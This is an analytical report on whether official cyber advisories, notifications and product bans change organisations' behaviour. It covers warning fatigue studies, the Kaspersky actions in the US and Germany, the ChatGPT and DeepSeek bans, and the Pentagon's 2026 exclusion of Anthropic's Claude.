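Warnings can also work through an organisation's suppliers. Nurse cites older research which found that software makers release patches faster when a CERT or similar body discloses the flaw. Their customers benefit without having to read the warning. But dependence on suppliers can delay patching. A member of the municipal CSIRT told Ethembabaoglu and colleagues that organisations with outsourced IT sometimes wait up to a month for the supplier to deal with a patch request.

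### When fixing the problem is someone else's job

Some recipients understand a warning and still don't fix the problem. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) conducted interviews between August 2024 and June 2025 with 24 people from 11 countries who worked at web hosting companies or at web agencies, which build and manage sites for clients. Hosting companies receive many notifications because their contact details are easy to find, but the fault is often in a customer's website.

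All but three participants were familiar with such notifications. Four had received advisories or requests from government agencies, CERTs or the police, and participants generally considered these senders reliable. Most participants cared more about evidence of the fault than about the style of the email.

Their next step depended on the problem. If criminals were already using a site to steal passwords or spread malicious software, almost all would remove the harmful content. If the site had a flaw that someone might exploit later, they typically forwarded the message to the customer or did nothing. They saw the hosting company's job as keeping the servers running, and the website's code as the responsibility of the customer or the customer's web agency. Hosting is also cheap, so a careful repair could cost more than the customer pays. An employee of one large company said it had a "bajillion"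 tickets to handle.

Legal risk could encourage updates or discourage them. One company kept its own systems up to date because it could be liable if attackers stole personal data through an old flaw. But a company that changes a customer's code may be liable if the site then breaks, so some asked for a signed waiver first. Commercial incentives could be a bigger obstacle. One web agency did not give existing customers security updates to its own software, partly because their sites were customised and partly to encourage them to buy a new version.

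Many of the Dutch municipal staff had not known about the problem, so a notification that reached the right person might have helped. The hosting companies, however, often did know, and a clearer email would not have changed their contracts or prices. Three companies that served large businesses or public bodies took security more seriously, which suggests that customers can get better protection if they demand it and pay for it.

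A similar gap could arise with AI agents. A supplier that runs an agent for hundreds of companies might secure its own servers and leave each customer to decide what the agent can access, while the customer assumes that the supplier has chosen safe settings. The May guidance cannot settle which of them must act, but their contract might if its drafters considered the question.

### Who would act on advice about AI

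A small business may have no security team to receive the advice. Most British businesses in DSIT's survey recalled some official campaign or guidance when prompted, but far fewer knew of any one source. In an earlier edition of the survey, only 12% of businesses and 15% of charities knew of the government's 10 Steps guidance, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey*.

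These averages probably vary widely by organisation size. In the same edition, 75% of large businesses had a plan for responding to cyber incidents, compared with 53% of medium ones. Tiefenau and colleagues found that 58% of administrators at companies with more than 250 employees had a written process for updates, compared with 26% at smaller companies. A company without a process for routine updates is unlikely to have one for reviewing what its AI agents may do.

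In larger organisations, a security team may well read the advice but may not be able to carry it out. With ordinary software flaws, readers usually have some influence. About 93% of the advisory users that Wunder and colleagues surveyed were at least partly involved in deciding what to do. Advice about AI agents also concerns what the organisation buys, which tools its staff use and what access each agent gets. None of these studies covered who makes those decisions, so the best available evidence is how organisations handle other software.

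Security teams often have little control over purchases. One municipal interviewee told Ethembabaoglu's team about a vulnerable system the municipality used because "someone in our organization opted for that product". The security team isolated it and pressed colleagues to act. The interviewee thought retiring the system was the only real solution, but the municipality kept it for business reasons. Other interviewees said they could set security requirements when the municipality invited bids, but had little power once a supplier was in place. Suppliers often refused to let them scan their systems, and one would not share its logs. A customer in that position could not follow the May guidance's advice to monitor an agent continuously.

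Organisations also have incomplete control over what their staff use. In Tiefenau and colleagues' survey, conducted in 2018, 25 of the 67 administrators agreed at least somewhat that users often install software without the administrator's knowledge, while 34 disagreed. Current AI tools did not exist then, and many of them run in a web browser without installation, so they may be even easier to miss. Most of the municipal interviewees already lacked a clear overview of the online platforms their organisations used.

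Permissions may be harder still, because they depend on how a department does its work. One of the Dutch IT organisations ran the servers for several municipalities, while a small team at each municipality managed the applications on them. The security staff knew about a vulnerable application but had no authority to change it, and they could not predict how a patch would affect the services that relied on it. The same problem could easily arise with an agent that pays suppliers. The security team might control the agent's account, but the finance department would know which payments the agent needs to make, and would have to make them itself if the agent lost access.

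Suppose the finance department has bought such an agent as an add-on to its accounting software. A security officer who reads the May guidance must first find out that the agent exists, then persuade the head of finance to restrict it, and perhaps ask the supplier to change the agent's settings. The guidance could help the officer persuade the head of finance, as advisories helped the municipal employee whose colleagues wouldn't take the security team's word. But the head of finance might reply that the same agencies also encourage organisations to adopt AI.

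Advice to company directors avoids part of this problem, because a board can overrule a department. But a board could work through the immediate priorities in the Australian guidance for directors without asking which payments the finance department's agent can make.

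## Whether frequent warnings lose their effect

People who read security advisories already receive many, and may pay less attention as the number grows. Government agencies issued a further series of notices, about AI, in 2026.

The term "warning fatigue" covers three different problems. Habituation means that people respond less to a signal after seeing it many times, as when they close a pop-up without reading it. Overload means that people receive more messages than they have time to deal with, even if they would read each one carefully given the time. Loss of credibility means that so many warnings have been false alarms that people reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

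An agency that confused these problems could easily choose the wrong remedy. Changing the look of a message may reduce habituation, but it does not help a team with no spare hours, which needs fewer messages or software that filters out the irrelevant ones. A team that has searched its servers in response to ten false alarms needs more accurate warnings.

### How many warnings organisations get

The 4,400 Australian warnings that The Straits Times reported were notifications, not public advisories. Martin (2026), in *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, quotes the Australian Signals Directorate as saying the count covers over 2,200 individual notifications, plus collective notifications to more than 2,100 entities.

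The Australian Signals Directorate's reported rise of almost 80% is hard to reconcile with the previous year's total, which its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025) gave as more than 1,700. A rise from 1,700 to 4,400 would be about 160%, while a rise of almost 80% implies a starting point of roughly 2,450. The Directorate probably changed what it counts, perhaps by adding collective notifications. If the 1,700 were all individual notifications, those rose by only about 30%.

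The Directorate also sends other kinds of message, which it counts separately. These are its figures for 2024–25:

| Kind of message | Number | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of potential malicious activity | Over 1,700 | Affected entities |
| "Cyber hygiene" reports | About 14,400 | About 3,900 organisations |
| Notifications of technical traces of an attack | About 11,000 | About 2,160 organisations |
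| Alerts, advisories, articles and other publications | 108 | The public or registered partners |

Somebody who read everything in the last row would have had about two items a week, which is manageable. Most organisations probably got no notifications. The Directorate's partnership programme had over 133,000 members in 2025, so even if each of the 4,400 notifications had gone to a different member, about 97% would have received none. If a security team is overloaded, the cause is therefore more likely to be the combined output of software makers, security companies and several governments than one agency's messages.

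Too few notifications may be a bigger problem than too many. According to Martin, Britain's NCSC notified only about 2% of the organisations it detected being attacked.

### Habituation to messages on a screen

Most experiments on habituation test how one person responds to messages on a screen. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, put 15 people in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Among other images, participants saw ordinary security warnings four times a day, and warnings that kept changing in appearance, with an added symbol, a red background or an animation. Activity in parts of the brain that process vision fell as the same warnings reappeared. An eye tracker showed that a participant's gaze settled on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight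 and declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People can look at a warning less and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to install and rank three apps each weekday from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, the store showed a message listing the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card. On average, the students saw fewer than five of these messages a day, and about a third included a forbidden request.

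At the start, students rejected the risky apps 87% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 55% among those whose messages always looked the same and 76% among those whose messages varied. Since the researchers assigned the students to these groups at random, the gap of 21 percentage points is good evidence that the unchanging appearance contributed to the decline. It doesn't explain why the second group also got worse. Those students may have become partly habituated despite the variation, or bored. The researchers had checked that all the apps were safe, so the students may also have noticed that nothing bad happened to their phones and trusted the warnings less.

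Habituation can begin quickly. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing after the second exposure to a warning. Habituation can also make people miss new information. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. This is a reason for agencies to avoid putting new advice in a familiar template, although an email every few days is very different from a rapid series of pop-ups.

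A person may even be habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which habituation to routine notifications carried over to security warnings that resembled them. Less of it carried over when the warnings looked different or people had to respond to them in a different way. If the same happens with email, a company could pay less attention to an agency's first message after years of routine newsletters. This might be one reason, besides spam filters, why letters worked better than emails in two of the German notification experiments.

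However, people do heed some common warnings. Akhawe and Felt studied over 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers in *Alice in Warningland*. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing (sites that try to steal passwords), and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings that it could not verify a secure connection. For Chrome, that figure was 70.2%, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013).

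A high rate of ignored warnings doesn't prove that people have seen too many. Chrome users ignored warnings about one type of problem about twice as often as users of another browser did. Some of the gap may come from differences between the users or in how often each browser warned about harmless sites. But more people heeded Chrome's warning after Google redesigned it to make the safe choice more prominent, so the design probably mattered too.

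People's experience with a site also seems to affect whether they heed a warning about it. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that users ignored a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings, and that their browsing history and the site's reputation affected whether they did. A manager who has used an AI agent for months without trouble might similarly discount a general warning about agents.

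People sometimes ignore warnings because they are busy. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, studied security messages that interrupt another task. Slashdot reported that 87% of participants ignored a message that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They paid more attention when the message came at a quieter moment, such as after a video, so better timing would have helped them more than fewer warnings.

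These findings all concern individuals, and none shows that an organisation will stop acting on advisories. They may matter more for the human approval that the May guidance recommends for an agent's high-impact actions. An employee who approves an agent's payments, much like the students, reviews a long series of mostly harmless requests. The employee has more reason to be careful than a student earning course credit, but may also see far more requests. A company could follow the agencies' recommendation exactly and find within weeks that the approver was missing many of the bad requests.

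### Overload among professionals

Habituation is less of a threat to an organisation with a good process for handling advisories. The Dutch municipalities that turn each advisory into a task in an IT ticketing system don't depend on one person's attention, because the task stays open until someone deals with it. Overload is a bigger threat to them, because staff still have to do the tasks.

A hypothetical team with ten hours a week to assess advisories, at half an hour each, can assess 20. If 40 arrive and the team picks at random, it will miss half of the important ones on average. A more striking layout wouldn't help. But if software could remove 25 that concern products the organisation doesn't use, the team could assess all of the remaining 15. Such filtering is difficult in practice because many organisations struggle to match advisories to their own systems.

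The closest thing to a direct test of fatigue with official advisories comes from public health. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 528 doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health professionals in King County, Washington, to receive occasional public health messages by email, fax or text, or none. Interviewers telephoned five to ten days after each message to ask whether participants had received it and what it was about.

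Some participants also subscribed to the local health department's email lists, which sent other alerts and advisories. Each additional message a week from the department reduced the odds of remembering the study's message by 41%. If 60% of participants would otherwise have remembered it, one more message a week would reduce that to about 47%, with a plausible range of 37% to 57%.

This result is relevant because the recipients were professionals and the messages were official. But the researchers did not randomise the number of other messages, which depended on the time of year and on who had subscribed. Only 24% of participants had subscribed, and they may differ from other professionals in ways that affect their memory for such messages. The study also measured recall rather than action. A doctor who has read six advisories in a month may mix them up when asked about them by phone, yet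 have followed all six. Forgetting matters even less in a company that turns advisories into tickets.

The interviews also showed that recall can be unreliable. Interviewers asked some participants about a topic that neither the researchers nor the health department had sent a message about. Of those who remembered the real topic after prompting, 28% also claimed to remember the fake one. Some of the British businesses that recalled a government cyber campaign when DSIT's interviewers prompted them may also have been mistaken or just agreeing with the interviewer.

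No published experiment appears to have varied how many cyber advisories organisations receive and then measured how they responded. An agency could run one fairly easily by choosing half of its subscribers at random to receive only advisories about products they use, while the rest still received everything. Scans could then show which group fixed its internet-facing flaws faster. This would directly test whether organisations are overloaded by advisories, at least for patching.

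Until someone does this, agencies that cut back on warnings to prevent fatigue are mostly guessing, and they may do harm. The Dutch national authority held back some notifications to avoid fatigue, while some municipalities took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

### False alarms and credibility

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, can show how much a warning should change an organisation's mind. Take an invented threat that affects 5% of organisations. An agency's warnings reach 90% of the affected organisations, but also 10% of the unaffected ones. The chance that an organisation with a warning is really affected is

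(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

If 50 of 1,000 organisations are affected, and the agency warns 45 of them and 95 (10%) of the 950 unaffected ones, 45 of its 140 warnings are correct, or 32%. If it instead warned 40% of the unaffected organisations, which is 380, 45 of its 425 warnings would be correct, or 11%.

Whether that fall matters depends on what a response costs. Suppose checking for the problem costs £1,000 in staff time, and finding it early saves £5,000. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of being affected is above 20%, so an organisation should check at 32% but not at 11%. If every organisation reasoned like this, the less accurate warnings would achieve nothing, because all 45 affected organisations that got one would ignore it, even though none of them was tired or careless.

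The agency could get organisations to respond again by issuing warnings more selectively or by making the check cheaper. If a free tool cut the cost to £300, checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem was above 6%, so organisations would have reason to act on even the less accurate warnings. False alarms therefore discourage organisations most when the recommended action is expensive.

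One Australian case gives a rough idea of how often organisations that receive a warning turn out to have had an incident. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate alerted 340 organisations to flaws in cPanel, a web hosting program. Martin reports that more than 60 incidents were confirmed as a result. If each was at a different organisation, about 18% of the recipients had an incident. Others may have been affected but not checked, or not told the Directorate.

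Across all of its notifications that year, the Directorate helped victims identify more than 360 incidents, about 8 for every 100 notifications. Many notifications are meant to prevent an incident, so the other 92 were not necessarily false alarms. If a company patches its server in time and no incident follows, its managers may conclude that the warning was unnecessary, so even an effective warning can lose credibility. The Directorate does not say how many recipients acted.

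Research on tornado warnings in the United States is mixed on how much past false alarms matter. Some studies link a higher local rate of false alarms to more deaths and injuries from tornadoes. Others find that the local rate makes no difference to whether people take shelter. One possible reason is that many residents don't know how often their local warnings have been wrong. Most organisations would know even less about a cyber agency's record, since few get enough notifications to judge it. These studies also concern households deciding whether to take shelter for a short time, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a business tool.

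Professionals who receive automated alerts all day see many false alarms. Baseman and colleagues cite research in which doctors overrode more than 90% of drug safety alerts without looking at them. The reasons given in that research include irrelevant alerts, unclear information and unnecessary interruptions, so it is hard to tell whether the doctors were overloaded or had stopped trusting the alerts. Security analysts who monitor company networks also receive many alarms that have harmless causes, and checking them leaves less time to read advisories. But analysts who distrust a detection tool because of its false alarms may still trust a government agency that writes to them twice a week.

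Advice about AI agents is unlikely to produce an obvious false alarm, because it doesn't claim that any particular company has a problem. Managers may still treat a year without an incident as proof that the agencies exaggerated, though it is very weak evidence of that. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk from its agent is 1% or 3%. A year without an incident would have a 99% chance in the first case and a 97% chance in the second. After one such year, the company should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 49.5%, and after ten, to about 45%. Managers probably lower it much more than that, so it would help if agencies explained that they expect most companies to have no serious incident in any one year.

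### The case for repetition

There is a reasonable argument for repeating warnings. The person who should act on an advisory may be on holiday when it arrives, or may not have joined the company yet. A budget request that fails in March may succeed in September if the subject is still in the news. Publicity can also prompt some organisations to act. Martin describes an Australian bank that reported an attempted fraud against its help desk after seeing press coverage of similar attacks.

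Repetition can be worthwhile even if each message gets less attention than the last. Suppose the right person has a 30% chance of reading the first message, and the chance falls by a third each time, to 20% for the second and about 13% for the third. The chance that the person reads at least one of the three is 51%, compared with 30% if the agency had stopped after one. This assumes that the chances are independent. If the person has a rule that files the agency's emails unread, sending more of them won't help. Reminders probably helped in the German experiment on Google Analytics, but the owners in that study had a specific fault that was easy to fix.

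Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered after a day without warnings and that varied messages kept more of their effect. An agency that repeats a recommendation every few months, with a new incident or example each time, should therefore lose much less attention than one that sends the same reminder every week.

Repeating one message can also draw attention away from others. In the public health study, the extra messages made people less likely to remember a different one. By analogy, an agency that issues many notices about AI might keep AI on boards' agendas while distracting them from an urgent patch. It would need to count that loss when judging whether its campaign had worked.

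Repeated warnings can remind organisations of the advice on AI agents only if they include that advice. The main page of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, published in October 2026, lists three key actions. One is that Australian organisations "must embrace AI to improve resilience" while preparing for attackers who misuse it. The others concern basic security practices and reporting incidents. None repeats the recommendation, made less than six months earlier, to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks.

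## Official warnings and bans aimed at named products

Following a government warning against a named product means giving up something useful, as does following the May guidance for a company whose AI agent does valuable work. But replacing a product is easier than doing without an agent, because another supplier usually sells something similar. Suppose a government warns against the supplier of the hypothetical company's agent, which brings in £200,000 a year. If a rival's agent would bring in £190,000 and switching would cost the equivalent of £10,000 a year, following the warning would cost the company £20,000 a year, compared with £200,000 for having no agent. Suppose also that switching halves the risk of a £2 million loss. If the warning raises the company's estimate of that risk from 1% to 3% a year, switching would reduce its expected losses by £30,000 a year, which is more than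 the switch costs, so the company should switch. The same warning would not persuade it to manage without an agent. Companies' responses to product warnings therefore probably overstate how readily they would keep AI away from valuable work.

It also helps that a technician can search a network for a named product.

Governments have acted against named products in quite different ways:

| Official action | Who had to obey | What it required or advised |
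|---|---|---|
| US removal order on Kaspersky, 2017 | Federal agencies | Find and remove its products |
| German warning about Kaspersky, 2022 | Nobody | Replace its antivirus software |
| Italian ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI | Stop offering ChatGPT in Italy |
| US sales ban on Kaspersky, 2024 | Kaspersky | Stop selling and updating its software in the US |
| US Navy and Australian bans on DeepSeek, 2025 | Navy personnel; Australian departments | Stop using its products |
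| Pentagon exclusion of Anthropic, 2026 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Remove Claude from Pentagon systems and defence work |

### The US order to remove Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Russian company best known for its antivirus software. Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to find malicious files, and it regularly contacts its maker's servers for updates. American and German officials feared that the Russian government could exploit this access. Like the concern about AI agents, theirs was about what a system with broad access might do, rather than a particular fault that a patch could fix.

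In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. Agencies had 30 days to report whether they had any. CISA's *BOD 17-01*, the text of the order, gave them until day 60 to write a removal plan and required them to start carrying it out after day 90.

By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had complied, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). Agencies later did much worse at meeting patching deadlines, but at this stage they could comply with the Kaspersky order just by searching their systems and making a plan. Only 15% of agencies had found any Kaspersky software, and a DHS official later told Defense Daily that the figure was 13%, so most agencies had none to remove. The few that missed the deadline were very small and needed DHS's help with the search.

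Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017) reported that most of the agencies that found Kaspersky had not bought it directly but had received it as part of a larger package of security services. Companies may similarly acquire AI agents inside other software without anyone deciding to buy one. An order to search for such products can uncover them, whereas advice to use agents carefully may never reach anyone who knows they are there.

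The order also required agencies to count the affected devices. The government could then measure removal against that count. It usually has no such baseline when it issues an advisory.

Congress later put the federal ban into law. *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, by Umbelino and Olcott, reports that the security ratings company Bitsight still saw several federal organisations connecting to Kaspersky's servers in mid-2024. Bitsight records which internet addresses contact Kaspersky's update servers and works out which organisations own those addresses. Some of the connections may come from people testing or researching the software, so the result doesn't prove that any agency still relied on it for protection.

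The 2017 order did not bind private companies, but it made the government's view of the product clear. Almost seven years later, Bitsight found signs of Kaspersky at 238 of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. This count probably exaggerates use by large companies, because one laptop at a foreign subsidiary could be enough to include a company with 50,000 computers. Bitsight has no comparable figure from before the order, so its data cannot show how many companies had stopped using Kaspersky by then.

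### Germany's warning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, that users replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It addressed the recommendation to everyone, from households to large companies. Computer Weekly's *German authorities warn on Kaspersky but stop short of ban* stressed that this was a formal recommendation, not a ban.

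The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) estimated that Kaspersky probably had around 10% of the market and noted that the BSI had no proof of a concrete threat from the products. The law did not regulate how those responsible should respond to the warning, so a manager could lawfully ignore it, but would have found it hard to explain that decision if attackers had then used the software to break in.

Many users could easily replace the product. The BSI suggested turning on the operating system's built-in virus protection or installing any other antivirus program. It told companies to consider in their risk management how deeply antivirus software can reach into their systems.

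Kaspersky (2022) replied that the BSI had acted on political grounds and not on a technical assessment of its products. The dispute continues. According to heise online's *Kaspersky*, the company argues that the BSI's own documents show the office had found no signs of danger, and it puts the damage from the warning in the hundreds of millions. Some critics suspected a political motive, though nobody has substantiated it. Others thought the BSI had waited far too long. Kaspersky's attempts to obtain an interim court order failed, as did its constitutional complaint, but it had not started a full lawsuit. In early 2026 the BSI said its reasons had not changed. The Kaspersky warning was still the only public product warning the office had ever issued.

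The best evidence that the warning had commercial effects comes from Kaspersky itself. In Kaspersky Labs GmbH's *Report on the Audit of the Annual Financial Statements* for 2024, the German subsidiary's managers reported that leading media companies had stopped running its advertisements, trade fairs had turned it away, and resellers to both consumers and businesses had dropped its products or suspended sales. They also reported that competitors had offered steep discounts to win over its customers.

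If this account is right, much of the warning's effect may have come through suppliers. A dentist whose IT supplier stopped selling Kaspersky would have ended up with a different product, even without hearing of the BSI. The May guidance on AI agents is unlikely to work this way, because it names no product that a reseller could drop, and suppliers can earn more by selling agents that do more.

Kaspersky has a reason to blame the warning, since it wants the BSI to withdraw it. The war is an obvious alternative explanation, and the managers mentioned it together with the warning. In March 2022, many German companies would have been reluctant to be seen buying or advertising a Russian product whatever the BSI said. If resellers were just as quick to drop Russian software that the BSI never warned about, the warning probably added little.

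The subsidiary's turnover later recovered somewhat, from €16.3 million in 2023 to €19.1 million in 2024, while the warning was still in force. This doesn't show that German organisations were returning in large numbers, because the subsidiary sells mainly to distributors, serves consumers as well as businesses, and earns part of its income by doing marketing for the rest of the group. Two years of turnover also can't show how far sales had fallen from their level before the warning.

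### Comparing the warning with the US sales ban

On 20 June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and other security products in the United States. From 29 September, the company could not update software that customers already had. The ban was the first under an executive order on foreign technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*. The department's main concern was that Kaspersky is subject to Russian law. The company denied that it was a security threat, according to AP's *Cybersecurity firm Kaspersky denies that it is a security threat* (2024).

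The ban mainly restricted the seller, while the government encouraged organisations that already used the software to find alternatives. But antivirus software without updates gradually stops recognising new threats. The ban would therefore soon make the product less useful, which reduced what customers lost by switching in a way that an advisory can't.

Bitsight counted users again on 30 November, two months after the updates had to stop. Umbelino and Olcott reported in *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* that the number of American organisations contacting Kaspersky's update servers had fallen by 58% since April. More than 1,000 still did so, including 19 government agencies. In Germany, which had only a warning, the number had fallen by 69%.

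The German BSI's warning against Kaspersky's software was already two years old when Bitsight's comparison began in April 2024, so its apparent advantage over the American ban may be misleading. Organisations that had followed the warning promptly were no longer in the count, and the 69% refers only to those still connecting to Kaspersky's servers at that point. Something that happened in 2024 probably changed their behaviour, and Umbelino and Olcott think it was the American ban.

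The worldwide figures fit that explanation. Across all countries, the number of organisations fell by about 64%, from nearly 22,000 to around 8,000. Germany's fall was only slightly larger, so its old warning can explain little of it. The American fall was slightly smaller, even though the ban directly affected only American customers. However, the ban may also have driven the decline elsewhere, for example because multinational companies replaced the software in all their offices at once. If so, subtracting the worldwide trend from the American figures would wrongly suggest that the ban had no effect at home.

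Differences in who contacts the servers could easily explain the gap between the two countries. Bitsight had found about 2,500 American organisations doing so in mid-2024, and technology companies were the largest group. Suppose 500 of them were only testing or studying the software and continued after the ban. A 58% fall would then mean that 1,450 organisations had stopped, or about 73% of the 2,000 real users, which is higher than the German figure.

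The American organisations also may not have chosen to switch. In September 2024, Kaspersky reportedly replaced its software on American customers' computers with another product, UltraAV, without warning. In Bitsight's data, these customers would look the same as those that decided to switch after considering the government's reasons.

Kaspersky (2025) says that the company's worldwide sales rose by 11% in 2024 to a record $822 million, and attributes part of this to growth in favourable markets. Record sales are hard to reconcile with the loss of almost two-thirds of its business users. Both could be true if the remaining customers bought much more, if many of the lost users had already paid, or if growth came from consumers. Kaspersky may also have changed how its products fetch updates, so that Bitsight could no longer see some of the connections. Both sources have a commercial interest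 in their figures, since Bitsight sells a service that tells customers where Kaspersky is in use, and Kaspersky is trying to reassure its own customers.

These data suggest that an action against a supplier can affect organisations far beyond the country that takes it, and that some copies of the product remain in place even after a ban. These may include forgotten installations, like some of the Dutch municipal systems, which organisations have to find before they can remove them. The data don't show whether warnings or bans work better.

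To compare the two fairly, researchers would need counts from the months around March 2022 and from similar countries that issued no warning. Even that comparison might understate the warning's effect, since companies in Austria, for example, may also have read the German news.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

AI tools are easier to get than antivirus software, because anyone with a browser can use many of them without asking the IT department. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gives some idea of how people respond when a government blocks an AI tool they find useful.

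Researchers used Italy's ban on ChatGPT mainly to study how the tool affects people's work. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that the ban's effects on output seemed to fade towards the end of the study period, which raised the question of whether Italians had found a way round it. The simplest ways were to use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, or Tor, a free system for using the internet anonymously.

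*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software development, reports that searches for "VPN" in Italy rose significantly during the ChatGPT ban and returned to their earlier level when it ended. This pattern fits a temporary effort to get around the ban better than a general rise in interest in privacy. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who searched for "VPN" may not have installed one or used it to reach ChatGPT.

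Workarounds also distort measurements of a ban's effect. If losing access changes a person's output by E, and a share s of users get round the ban, the average change that researchers measure is

(1 − s) × E

*Beyond Code* gives users getting round the ban as one reason its estimates may be too low. If losing ChatGPT lowers output by 10% but 30% of users get round the ban, the measured fall is only 7%.

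A count of visits to the banned site would err in the opposite direction. It would miss people using VPNs, who appear to be in another country, and so make the ban look more successful than it was. Similarly, a company that blocks an AI tool on its office network might record no further use while employees paste the same documents into the tool on their phones. Data on workplace blocking are therefore a poor guide to what staff actually do.

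Governments began restricting DeepSeek soon after the Chinese company's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the US Navy banned the app on "security and ethical" grounds, and Italy banned it nationwide while its privacy regulator investigated how the company handled personal data. The Navy's ban and Australia's order to its government departments did not apply to private companies, which could treat them only as a hint.

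It would be hard to tell, even from good traffic data, whether companies took that hint. DeepSeek became famous almost overnight, so many people must have tried it once out of curiosity and gone back to their previous tool. Use would then have fallen after the official restrictions even if nobody had heard of them. News coverage of the restrictions might also have alarmed some readers and made others curious enough to try the app.

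Comparing countries could remove some of the effect of fading novelty. Suppose DeepSeek's business users fell by 60% over two months in a country whose government restricted it, and by 45% in a similar country that took no action. Without the restriction, 55 of every 100 early users in the first country would probably have stayed, but only 40 did. The restriction and the local publicity about it would then account for the loss of 15 of those 55 users, or about 27%. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 60%.

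Separating the effect of an official action from the effect of its press coverage is harder, because the action works partly through that coverage. Researchers could compare companies that received the government's message directly with others in the same country that could only have read about it. They could also check whether use fell after critical news stories that no government had prompted.

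A company could delete the DeepSeek app and still use the R1 model, because DeepSeek released R1 for others to download and run on their own servers. This would deal with the worry about sending personal data to China, but not with the model's refusal to discuss topics that the Chinese government censors. Someone who counted visits to DeepSeek's website would record the company as having stopped using the product, even though the model was still running on the company's servers.

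A company could also comply fully with advice about DeepSeek by switching to an American chatbot, but if it gave the new one just as much access to its files, it would still be exposed to most of the risks in the May guidance. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* mentions a possible shift in the other direction, with stricter terms at OpenAI pushing people towards open models from outside the West. Action against one AI product may therefore lead organisations to switch suppliers without using AI any more carefully.

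### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used a security label against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from a court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company agree by 27 February to allow all lawful uses, but it refused.

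On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. The exclusion also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The government argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that might stop its product from working as the military needs. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing national security functions that the department considered covered by its contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic argues that the government punished it for refusing a demand. It told the court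 that the decision exposes other American companies to the same treatment, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Courts have so far ruled once for Anthropic and once for the government. In August a federal judge in California ruled against a parallel designation made under a different rule. She found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

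On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court was likely to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude in the meantime.

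The Pentagon worried that Claude would not do what its users wanted, which is almost the reverse of the six agencies' worry in the May guidance that an AI agent will do things its users did not want. A retailer has little reason to fear that Anthropic will block a national security function, so one that kept using Claude after March 2026 would not be ignoring a warning about its own risks. Its decision would therefore reveal little about how it treats official advice on AI.

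Defence contractors' response would also be hard to interpret, because a contractor that removed Claude from its Pentagon work may have done so only to keep its contracts. Its commercial work, which the exclusion doesn't cover, would be more informative. If many contractors also stopped using Claude there, the government's label might have persuaded them that the product was risky, although some might have found it too expensive to run separate AI systems for the Pentagon and other customers.

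## AI adoption since the advisories

American businesses kept adopting AI after the six agencies published their guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. In mid-April, 19.8% of firms with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By early October the figure was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces US Census Bureau data.

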